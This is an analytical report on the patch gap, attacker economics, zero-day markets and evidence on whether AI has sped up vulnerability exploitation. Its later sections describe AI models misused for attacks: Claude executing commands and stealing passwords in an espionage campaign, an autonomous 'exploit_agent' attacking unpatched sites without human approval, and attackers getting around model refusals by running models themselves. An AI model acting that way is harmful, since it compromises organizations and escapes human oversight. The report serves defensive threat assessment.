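| After a CVE appears, with 7 months' delay | 44 | 85–86% |

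The figures are ranges because many reports give only the month of an attack. When a company updated in the same month it was attacked, the lower figure is calculated as if the update came first, and the higher figure as if the attack did.

According to the abstract, a company that waits one month to update has 4.9 times the odds of compromise of one that updates immediately. The probability of compromise rises from 22% to 58%, a factor of 2.6. This factor is smaller than 4.9 because odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. These probabilities assume the favorable order of events. In the unfavorable order, 58% of campaigns could succeed against the company that updates immediately and 64% against the one that waits a month.

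For 26 of the 72 campaigns, the outcome for the fastest company depends on whether the update or the attack came first within a single month. This supports the idea that days matter soon after a release, but the data can't show how often the update would have come first.

The probabilities are upper limits. Di Tizio and colleagues assume that a campaign, once begun, continues until 2020, which gives attackers more chances to compromise every company that is slow to update. They also assume that an attack succeeds if the company runs a vulnerable version. But a company that blocks an exploit may still be compromised by the same group in another way, since 190 of the 352 campaigns used no known vulnerability.

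The results also don't transfer easily to today's edge devices. Most of the campaigns that exploited a vulnerability sent targets a malicious email, and only seven attacked an application exposed to the internet. Flash Player, a frequent target in the study, no longer receives updates.

The more durable result is that a company could install far fewer updates with little change in risk. A company that waited for a CVE to appear needed 44 updates instead of about 350, and faced almost the same risk as one that installed every release with the same delay. Choosing which updates to install saved a lot of work, but it didn't make up for installing them late.

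### Why a released patch takes weeks to install

An update can break the software that depends on it, so companies test it first. Security fixes often ship with new features, which gives testers more to check. Di Tizio and colleagues cite research on about 28,000 companies, which found that a company needs more than 200 days to update 90% of its machines to a version without known vulnerabilities.

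Downtime is a bigger obstacle for shared equipment. A laptop can restart overnight, but restarting the clinic's gateway cuts off everyone who works from home. Many organizations allow such changes only at agreed times, and the update is often manual. Qualys gives medians of 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 231 days for one in F5's network equipment, and 232 days for the Cisco flaw.

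Some machines can't get a patch because the maker has stopped supporting them. Such a firewall stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it or takes it offline, which takes money as well as a technician. Di Tizio and colleagues note, using the example of Internet Explorer, that products can remain in use, and under attack, after support ends. Other machines go unpatched because nobody knows who is responsible for them.

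Owners also have so many flaws to fix that they must prioritize, and a bad choice takes time away from a more dangerous flaw. Leaving a machine unpatched can be reasonable if other controls protect it. Verizon's count of partly patched vulnerabilities includes both these decisions and neglect, and can't be used to tell them apart.

### Three days for federal agencies

The US government has moved towards shorter deadlines for fewer flaws. A 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, which created the CISA catalog in 2021, normally allowed two weeks for newly listed flaws with recent CVEs. It required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

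On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, to harmonize and improve both. It requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer work on low-risk ones. One of its stated reasons is that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation. The directive's text, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases the deadline for each vulnerable machine on four questions:

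- Is the machine publicly exposed?
- Is the vulnerability in the CISA catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total or only partial control of the machine?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Agencies have to answer the first themselves, so the directive also requires them to identify and tag their exposed machines. In effect, CISA treats some instances as more reachable than others.

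The shortest deadline is three days. Tenable says it applies to every cataloged vulnerability that gives total control, whether or not the machine is exposed, and that agencies must also check for signs of intrusion in these cases. According to VulnCheck, agencies have 180 days from the date of issue to start meeting the deadlines, which means 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules. The legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management* calls three days "extremely aggressive" and notes that the deadline assumes a patch or another remedy already exists.

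A three-day deadline is very short, given that 68% of instances are still open a week after listing. If agencies met it, an attacker's speed would matter more. Suppose owners patch 100 instances at a steady pace over three days. An attacker ready on day 0 would have 150 instance-days to exploit, while one ready on day 7 would have none.

The deadline would not have protected the clinic in the Tarnbrook example, even if the directive had applied to it. The catalog listed the flaw on 5 May, and the intruders broke in on 6 May. If the three days run from the listing, the clinic could have met the deadline by installing the patch on 8 May, two days after the break-in. Only the check for signs of intrusion would have given it a chance of finding the intruders.

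## Why attackers reuse known vulnerabilities, and who uses zero-days

Many machines stay unpatched for months, so an attacker with a working exploit often has little reason to build or buy another. Getting an exploit takes time or money once, and using it on one more machine takes almost no more of either. AI that reduces the initial time or money needed could lead to many more attacks if that is what limits attackers, but it would change much less if they mainly lack something else.

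### When a second exploit pays

Suppose a criminal has an exploit for a program that runs on 10,000 machines. Owners patch 1% of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, and each machine is worth an average of $10 to the criminal before its owner patches it. A newer flaw affects all 10,000 machines, and an exploit for it would cost $40,000.

The new exploit would add nothing on the first day, because the old one still works on every machine. It would pay for itself only once it could break into 4,000 machines that the old one no longer could, which takes 51 days of patching. If it cost $10,000, it would need only 1,000 such machines, and the criminal could profitably switch after 11 days.

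If one update fixed both flaws, the second exploit wouldn't give the attacker access to any more machines, so even a very cheap one would be a waste of money.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, apply this reasoning to mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar machines rather than chosen victims. In their model, the number of machines still open to an exploit after *t* days is:

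*open machines = N × θ × e^(−λt)*

*N* is the number of machines, *θ* is the share with the flaw, and *λ* is the rate at which owners patch or otherwise protect them. Suppose each open machine earns the attacker *r* per day, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. A new exploit that opens an extra share *Δθ* of the machines then adds:

*extra income = r × N × Δθ ÷ (λ + δ)*

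The attacker weighs this income against the cost of developing a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues assume that maintaining an old one, for example by disguising it from antivirus programs, costs almost nothing. They predict that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait at least 100 to 400 days before adding a new exploit. If developing exploits cost nothing, attackers could use any flaw at any time, as much security advice assumes.

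To test the model, they used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks to see whether the later one exploited the same vulnerability as the earlier one. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a different vulnerability only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, estimated an exploit's life at two years. It also found that the arrival rate of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, rather than on how long attackers had known of the flaw.

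The main exception to the model is Internet Explorer 7, where attackers exploited two different flaws instead of the predicted one. This still supports the theory, because the second exploit took almost no work to make. The public exploit code for the two flaws was nearly identical, with parts rearranged and variables renamed. If AI makes most exploits that easy to make, the long delays in the Symantec records would be a poor guide to future delays.

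These findings may also be a poor guide to today's attacks. The data date from July 2013 and come from an antivirus company's customers. Attacks on browser plug-ins followed the predicted pattern, but the results for server software were mixed. Servers and edge devices are central to many current intrusions. The statistical model also explained at most 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

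Attackers may also be slow to replace exploits for other reasons. Allodi and colleagues consider whether only a handful of people can write reliable exploits, which would make skill the limit rather than reluctance to work. They think this unlikely because several sellers compete in underground markets. Attackers may also struggle to find trustworthy suppliers for the other parts of an attack. AI that builds exploits could make up for a lack of skill, but would help less with finding suppliers.

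### Old flaws under attack every day

More recent data also show heavy reuse. Verizon found recent attacks on 991 vulnerabilities in the CISA catalog, or 65% of its 1,526 entries in February 2026, using data from Empirical Security, a company that analyzes exploitation. Attackers targeted nearly half of the 991 almost daily. About 80% of that group had entered the CVE database before 2024, so owners had had roughly two years to patch them.

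The 80% doesn't prove that attackers prefer old flaws. CISA added only 245 of the catalog's entries in 2025, so older flaws would probably dominate even if attackers chose at random. Daily activity also doesn't mean daily break-ins, because a program set up years ago can keep trying the same exploit with almost no effort from the attacker, whether or not it still succeeds. For the other 535 entries, the data source may have had no way to detect attacks.

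Verizon also examined how likely attackers are to return to a flaw after a quiet period. It analyzed roughly 1.4 million observations of about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years. Each observation records the number of days since the last known exploitation and whether another attack followed within 30 days. The probability of renewed exploitation fell by about half after 30 quiet days, by half again at 90 days, and by half once more at around nine months. After about a year, it was roughly the same as for a flaw with no known exploitation.

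Verizon says this decay fits attackers who can only develop exploits and scan for a limited number of vulnerabilities at once, and warns that AI could change that limit. But the same curve could appear even if no attacker ever abandoned a flaw. Suppose attackers always exploit one flaw every day and another once a year. Any flaw that hasn't been exploited for 30 days must be the second one, so the chance of another attack soon is low. The decay still helps defenders decide what to patch first, because recent exploitation predicts more exploitation, but it is weaker evidence about attackers' capacity.

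### What a zero-day costs and how long it lasts

The best-known figures on how long zero-days last come from a 2017 study by RAND, a US research organization, of more than 200 vulnerabilities and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), 40% were still unknown to the public. The vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted ten years or more. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones.

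Saving three weeks of development matters little to someone who can keep a zero-day secret for years, because 22 days is less than 1% of 6.9 years. It matters much more when a patch has just been released, since owners may install it on more than half of the affected machines in that time.

RAND's lifetimes don't apply to every use of a zero-day. A spy agency that attacks a few people can hope to keep its exploit secret, but an attack on hundreds of companies is likely to expose the flaw quickly. In the 2025 campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, the attackers drew attention to their break-ins by sending extortion emails about seven weeks after the first reported exploitation.

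Newer work describes the market but gives few prices comparable with RAND's figures. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) treats zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. It is based on interviews with security researchers, intelligence officials and leaders of companies that find vulnerabilities, according to *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025). These people know the trade, but many of them would also gain from more government spending on it. Uren and Patrick Gray discuss the report in a podcast episode, *Comparing Chinese and American 0day pipelines*, whose summary says zero-days are becoming harder to find. It also says the United States buys a narrow range of stealthy, reliable exploits, while China looks for many more kinds.

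A high price doesn't necessarily mean that an exploit took a lot of work. RAND attributed most of the price to scarcity and to how much the exploit is worth to the buyer. DeSombre Bernsen told Lawfare that middlemen sell to other middlemen, each adding a markup, and that some flaws go for "crazy prices". AI could therefore reduce the developer's work without lowering the price buyers pay by the same proportion.

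Exploits for edge devices may be an exception to the high prices. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compares prices in Chinese, Western and Russian markets and argues that these exploits are cheap for the access they provide. If so, a state group can afford to use one widely, even if that gets it discovered and patched. Trend Micro sells security products and runs a program that buys vulnerabilities, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether the price is too low.

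### Spies, surveillance companies and criminals

In 2025, Charrier and colleagues for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors sell spyware and the exploits needed to install it, so a customer can use zero-days without being able to find any. The table gives the other attributions Charrier and colleagues report.

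| Users | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean state groups | Not given | 5 | 0 |
| Groups that want money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Surveillance vendors lead Google's count partly because they concentrate on phones and browsers, where a single attack often adds several zero-days to the count, while one flaw can be enough to enter a firewall. The count also includes only zero-days that somebody discovered and that Google could link to whoever used them. Google may have attributed none to North Korea simply because nobody caught its groups using them.

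It is also hard to see a trend in the Chinese figures. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) suggests that the fall from 12 to 5 may reflect a strategy of saving zero-days for selected operations. But it also counts ten in 2025, and a one-year drop is weak evidence of stockpiling.

Charrier and colleagues see signs that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits. More of them now attack soon after a flaw becomes public, and several otherwise separate groups may exploit the same flaw. Sharing lets more groups use an exploit without each having to develop its own. It could also speed up attacks on known vulnerabilities without any help from AI.

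Attackers are increasingly using zero-days against business technology. Products made for organizations accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, or 48%, up from 36 in 2024. About half of the 43 were in security and networking products. Browsers, once a favorite target, fell below 10% of the total, probably in part because they have become harder to exploit. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation attributed to state espionage groups involved network edge devices and security appliances. Intruders are hard to detect on these devices, so one exploit can give long-lasting access.

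The heaviest users of zero-days don't cause most recorded breaches. Among breaches where the type of outside attacker was identified, Verizon links close to 15% to state-affiliated groups and most of the rest to organized criminals. Criminals used at least nine zero-days in 2025. Google saw one group that overlaps with Evil Corp, a Russian criminal organization, use a zero-day to break into its targets, which Google had not seen the group do before. Assessors of near-term harm should therefore ask what would make zero-days worthwhile for more criminals.

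### One zero-day and more than 100 victims

The Oracle campaign, which had more than 100 victims by Verizon's count, shows when criminals consider a new flaw worth its cost. The targeted software, E-Business Suite, holds companies' financial and personnel records. Suspicious activity on customers' systems began by 10 July 2025, a month before the first reported exploitation. Executives received extortion emails from senders who claimed to belong to CL0P, an established extortion brand.

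Nobody has published what the exploit cost or what the group earned, but we can roughly estimate the earnings from Verizon's ransomware figures. The median ransom payment in 2025 was $139,875, and 31% of victims paid. If 100 Oracle victims paid at that rate and the median amount, the group would have earned about $4.3 million. Verizon also compared the victims named by ransomware groups with known payments, which suggests that only about 9% paid. At that rate, the group would have earned about $1.3 million. Large Oracle customers may pay more than the median, but victims whose systems still work may be less willing to pay.

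The criminals could also have bought access to other companies. Initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the way in, typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. One hundred administrator accounts would cost about $130,000. A zero-day that costs more than that is worth buying only if it provides something the brokers don't, such as simultaneous access to many wealthy companies that keep valuable data in the same program.

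It also saves work after the break-in. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2018) describes a two-phase attack in which the first phase yields some of the target's value and the rest requires further work inside the network. In its example, the target is worth 1,000, and the second phase costs 200 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the first phase yields at least three-quarters of the value, at most 250 remains. The attacker can then expect to gain no more than 80% of that, or 200, so continuing isn't profitable on average. The Oracle attackers were close to that situation, since the program they broke into already held the data they wanted.

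Few products have so many wealthy users and hold so much valuable data, but the group behind this kind of extortion has repeatedly found suitable ones. Charrier and colleagues link FIN11 (the main user of the CL0P brand) or associated groups to zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025.

### Exploits, targets or people

Attackers don't quickly use most of the exploits that become available, which suggests that they aren't short of exploits. *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* (Bettini, 2026) reports that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. By the end of that year, about 422 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Even if all of them had public exploit code, at least 96% of the vulnerabilities with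 exploits were not known to have been exploited.

Earlier research cited in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) also found this concentration, with the top 10% of vulnerabilities accounting for 90% of attacks in most types of software.

However, the number of exploits overstates the supply of useful ones. Condon says much of the growth came from AI-generated code, and that much of this code doesn't work or is fake. Many working exploits give the attacker little control or target products that few people use. About a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so some attackers must have developed exploits themselves or obtained them privately. Good exploits for valuable products may well be scarce, even though there are many exploits overall.

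Attackers who aren't particular about their victims also have plenty of reachable targets. Scanner data shows millions of unpatched vulnerability instances, and Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems whose management pages were reachable from the internet. Access brokers also sold entry through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, mostly two to three years after disclosure. An attacker who wants to enter one well-run company may find no reachable unpatched system there, and a zero-day can then be far more useful than a large collection of old exploits.

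Access prices suggest that ransomware groups are limited more by the work after a break-in than by getting in. With a median payment of $139,875 and 31% of victims paying, a completed attack brings in roughly $43,000 on average, more than 30 times the price of an administrator's account. If criminals lacked only access, they would compete for these accounts and push the price up. Much of the difference probably pays for people who explore the network, steal data, deploy the ransomware and negotiate, and for attacks that fail before the victim receives a demand.

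This estimate has a large margin of error. It uses a median payment where a mean would be better, and many of the accounts on sale may belong to companies that aren't worth attacking. The price also isn't evidence about espionage groups, which don't depend on ransom payments. But the estimate suggests that cheaper exploits alone would add fewer ransomware victims than the number of unpatched machines implies. AI that took over attackers' work inside the network could add many more, even if it used only exploits criminals already have.

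## How to tell whether AI has changed exploitation so far

Attackers use AI to work on vulnerabilities, but it is harder to establish whether AI leads them to break into more organizations or to break in sooner. Good evidence would combine a change in the exploitation trend after capable models appeared, attacks that investigators have traced to AI, and a way to rule out other causes. By November 2026, investigators had traced several attacks to AI and there were some signs that exploitation had risen, but nobody had shown that AI caused the rise.

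### A comparison that could isolate AI

Exploitation counts rise for many reasons. Catalogs add new sources, groups share exploits, and researchers publish more flaws for attackers to choose from. Comparing counts from before and after a model's release therefore mixes these causes with the effect of AI. An analyst can separate out AI's effect, at least roughly, by comparing the change in counts for flaws that AI should make much easier to exploit with the change for flaws where it should help less.

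Suppose a capable model comes out on 1 January. The figures below are invented and show how many flaws attackers exploited within a month of the patch. Fixes for closed appliances take more work to analyze than fixes for open-source programs, which anyone can read.

| Product type | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs | 40 | 72 | +80% |
| Closed appliances | 40 | 52 | +30% |

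If causes other than AI raised both counts by 30%, they would have brought the open-source count to 52. The other 20 cases are the estimated effect of AI. This estimate is too low if AI also helped attackers exploit the appliances, and too high if, say, a new network of decoys detected attacks only on open-source programs.

The date of the break is also uncertain. A developer may restrict a new model at first, so that attackers get access months after the announcement. Because models improve in many small steps, the effect may also be a gradual steepening that is hard to distinguish from an existing trend. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for real exploitation data.

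### Breach data that end in October 2025

In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Those breaches all happened by 31 October 2025, so the figure can't show the effect of models released in 2026. It may include some effect of earlier models, but the breach records give no way to isolate that effect.

Verizon's press release acknowledges that the data predate the latest models, yet it claims, without giving a measurement, that attackers use AI to shorten the time to exploit known vulnerabilities from "months to mere hours". Attackers do exploit some flaws within hours, but VulnCheck's median for 2025 was 120 days. Fast exploitation also predates capable AI. In Mandiant's 2018–19 data, about 29% of the flaws first exploited after a patch were exploited within a week.

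Verizon is more cautious in the full report. In a sidebar on AI vulnerability research, written in February 2026 and later updated, it says the effect on software flaws is hard to predict "without objective data at hand". It expects AI to be good at finding flaws in source code and asks whether AI will be equally good at fixing them. It advises organizations to prepare for a large number of patches and to put fewer machines on the internet. That many patches could lengthen the patch gap even if attackers got no faster, because companies already fail to fully patch most of the cataloged flaws on their networks.

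Mandiant's investigators similarly wrote in March 2026 that they did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches directly resulted from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

Some of the best evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For the 2026 DBIR, Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 accounts that it had sanctioned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. It sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. Of the 837 observations that concerned initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% (about 270) involved exploiting vulnerabilities.

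These figures show what attackers tried, not what worked. Phishing had the largest share of AI-assisted initial access, yet it began 16% of the breaches Verizon studied, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organizations more successful. That is plausible, but phishing's share could also have stayed constant because every kind of attack became more common. Likewise, exploitation's 32% share of AI-assisted initial access is not evidence that AI caused any of the 31% of breaches that began with exploitation.

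In Verizon's data, the median observation involved a technique for which ATT&CK lists 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one. Attackers therefore seem to use AI mostly for familiar work. But this doesn't show that they avoid new vulnerabilities, because ATT&CK classifies methods and not individual flaws. Breaking into a public web server is the same technique whether the flaw is a zero-day or has had a patch for three years.

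In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 banned accounts for Anthropic, covering March 2025 to March 2026. Verizon's study covers almost the same period and probably many of the same accounts, so the two studies should count as one piece of evidence. Of these 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network).

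The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly without any known victims. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the share could also have changed because Anthropic caught different attackers or watched them more or less closely.

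Neither study can measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it, because neither has a comparison group of similar attackers who had no AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This is consistent with AI narrowing the gap between them, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without Claude.

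Over the year, attackers asked for less help with phishing and malware and more with work inside networks, such as finding user accounts. That change may matter more for near-term harm than the exploitation figures, because the main limit on ransomware groups seems to be the work after the break-in.

In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude executed commands, exploited vulnerabilities and stole passwords, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. The attackers used 30 techniques, no more than many accounts with a medium risk score, so counting techniques would not have set them apart. They stood out because they had built software around the model that let it link the stages of an attack by itself.

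### Fourteen of 1,061

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) finds no sign that attackers prefer vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help. It combines Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative to get 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. By mid-2026, there was evidence of exploitation for 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities.

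But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the KEV-to-CVE ratio, which is the number of vulnerabilities first exploited in a half-year, including those published years earlier, divided by the number of CVEs published in that half-year. The 1.3% is based on one fixed set of vulnerabilities. A closer match to the 1.3% is the share of CVEs from the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days, which is about 0.6%.

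On that comparison, attackers exploited AI-credited flaws about twice as often as others. But with only 14 cases, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Some of the 1,061 flaws may also be older, giving attackers more time to exploit them. A higher rate wouldn't be surprising, since researchers tend to use AI on important software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest.

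The KEV-to-CVE ratio itself has fallen steeply. It was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, 1.9% in the first half of 2025, as VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) notes, and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. This looks reassuring, but the latest fall came entirely from the growth in CVEs. Garrity's growth rates, 10% for exploited vulnerabilities and 45% for CVEs, imply roughly these counts:

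| Period | First exploited | CVEs published | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 450 | 24,400 | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 495 | 35,400 | 1.4% |

Attackers started exploiting about 45 more vulnerabilities than in the previous half-year, but the ratio of exploited to published vulnerabilities fell by almost a quarter. AI can lower this ratio even while helping attackers. If researchers had used AI to publish another 10,000 minor flaws that nobody attacked, and attackers had used it to exploit 50 more vulnerabilities, the ratio would have dropped to 1.2%. The ratio is useful for judging how many newly published flaws need urgent attention, but not for judging whether AI has made attackers more productive.

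### The Project Glasswing figures

Garrity is most critical of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning that AI-assisted discovery could help attackers hijack systems or steal data. In May Anthropic said Claude had produced 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace only 126 to published CVEs, and only one of those had been exploited. Anthropic's public disclosure ledger launched with 1,611 entries and had not grown since, although more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. Garrity concludes that such capabilities are overhyped relative to the available evidence.

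Anthropic describes the project's purpose differently. According to Guru and colleagues, the company uses Glasswing to study what its most capable model can do in an attack before releasing the model widely, so that it can design safeguards before attackers have a similar one.

Garrity is right that outsiders can't verify the headline number. The 126 CVEs are about 0.5% of it. Some of the other findings may be duplicates or false alarms, but others may be waiting for a patch, or vendors may have fixed them without requesting a CVE. The single exploited flaw is weaker support for his argument. Anthropic warned about what attackers could do with such a model, but the 126 CVEs are flaws that Anthropic found and reported. If vendors fix such flaws promptly, we should expect little exploitation, however capable the model is.

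### Discoveries that attackers keep

Every count of publicly credited discoveries has the same problem, because researchers report the flaws they find with AI, while attackers keep theirs secret.

Suppose researchers use AI to find and report 1,000 flaws, and attackers later exploit 13 of them. Other attackers use AI to find 100 more flaws and secretly exploit 40. Investigators discover ten of those 40 and list them as zero-days, with no indication of how the attackers found them. The published exploitation rate for AI-discovered flaws would be 1.3% however many flaws attackers find with AI themselves, because it includes only flaws that are known to have been found with AI.

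Even researchers' use of AI often goes unrecorded. CVE records have no standard label for it, and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which summarizes research by Google.

Credited discoveries do help show whether researchers' use of AI gives attackers more known vulnerabilities to exploit. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Google regards exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

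When AI is publicly credited with finding a flaw, that doesn't show how an attacker learned of it, as a case from October 2026 illustrates. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that one researcher used AI for a week to find decade-old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. A cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch. The attacker may have found the flaws independently, with or without AI, or learned of the researcher's work.

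### Attacks traced to AI

In May 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack. The exploit let an intruder with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use.

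Google has "high confidence" that AI supported both the discovery of the flaw and the development of the exploit. The evidence that AI helped develop the exploit is stronger. The script contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of AI-written code. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at noticing and older scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

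According to the same report, APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published CVEs and check exploit code. Google says that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. Groups linked to China used AI to look for new flaws in devices such as routers, and some attackers experimented with using a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports to guide a model's search. This evidence is mostly about how attackers used AI tools, and Google doesn't connect that use to a count of victims.

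On 16 November, Google announced its next major report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). It describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left open to the internet. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes how the system compared popular web applications before and after security fixes, worked out what the fixes had changed, wrote exploits and attacked sites that hadn't updated, all without a person's approval. The server also held data stolen from victims.

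This is the clearest example so far of attackers using AI to exploit the patch gap. According to Hindustan Times, Google explains the focus on known vulnerabilities by saying that a model looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program, while one working from a patch has far less to read. The case shows that attackers have built such a system and aimed it at real sites, but it doesn't show how many break-ins the system achieved that an ordinary attacker would not have.

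Google's report also mentions an attack on PaperCut, a print management program. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), attackers probably helped by a language model launched a campaign against hundreds of organizations four days after two flaws in the program became public in August. Human attackers have often been as fast, so to attribute the speed to AI, investigators would need to know how long the same people would have taken without it.

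The number of attacks traced to AI is a poor guide to how many actually used it. An attacker who deletes the telltale comments from an AI-written exploit leaves investigators little evidence that AI wrote it. Fully automated systems currently produce conspicuous traffic and recognizable code, so they may be easier to catch than human intruders. Investigators may therefore see a large share of the autonomous attacks but miss most of those in which AI only wrote the exploit.

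### Minutes and dollars per exploit

Laboratory tests measure exploit building more directly. CVE-GENIE is a system that sets up a copy of the vulnerable software and tries to reproduce the attack. *FORGE* (2026) gives its success rate as 51% of 841 CVEs, at $2.77 each. If that is the average cost of an attempt, each success cost about $5.40. Of the failures, 110 came from problems setting up the software and 198 from limits on time or money, so a larger budget would probably have raised the success rate.

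*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports that another system, VulnSage, took about eight minutes and $0.97 per case on average, including failures. Its successful attempts on JavaScript programs averaged less than four minutes. The cases were alerts about possible flaws, not necessarily published CVEs, so these times only suggest how quickly a similar system could work from a public description.

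Eight minutes and the 22 days that RAND's exploit developers typically needed are times for different tasks, so they don't show that AI is thousands of times faster. RAND's developers were building exploits for zero-days that had to work reliably against real targets. A laboratory exploit has to work only once, on a copy of the software that the researchers control. Attackers also have to find reachable machines and get past other defenses.

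The cost figures matter more for attackers' choices. In the earlier example of a criminal who earns $10 from each machine, a new exploit for $40,000 paid for itself only after 51 days. One that costs $5 would pay for itself with a single machine that the old exploit couldn't open. Even if making a laboratory exploit reliable cost a hundred times as much, about 50 such machines would cover it. That would remove much of the reason for attackers to keep reusing old exploits, provided they have the people and tools to use new ones.

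Models' safeguards hold some attackers back. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) finds that commercial models often refuse to write exploits and that the strongest ones can be expensive to use. Attackers can get around refusals by running models themselves, as the operator of exploit_agent did with some of its models. All these papers date from June 2026 or earlier, so they can't show what later models can do.

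### Exploitation data from the second half of 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The table gives monthly averages, with known vulnerabilities calculated as the total minus the zero-days.

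| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Google suggests that most of the growth came from known vulnerabilities, possibly because attackers use AI to analyze patches and published exploit code. In the table, known vulnerabilities account for four of the seven extra cases a month, but the zero-day averages are rounded. Google separately counted 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month. With that figure, known vulnerabilities and zero-days each account for 3.5 of the extra cases.

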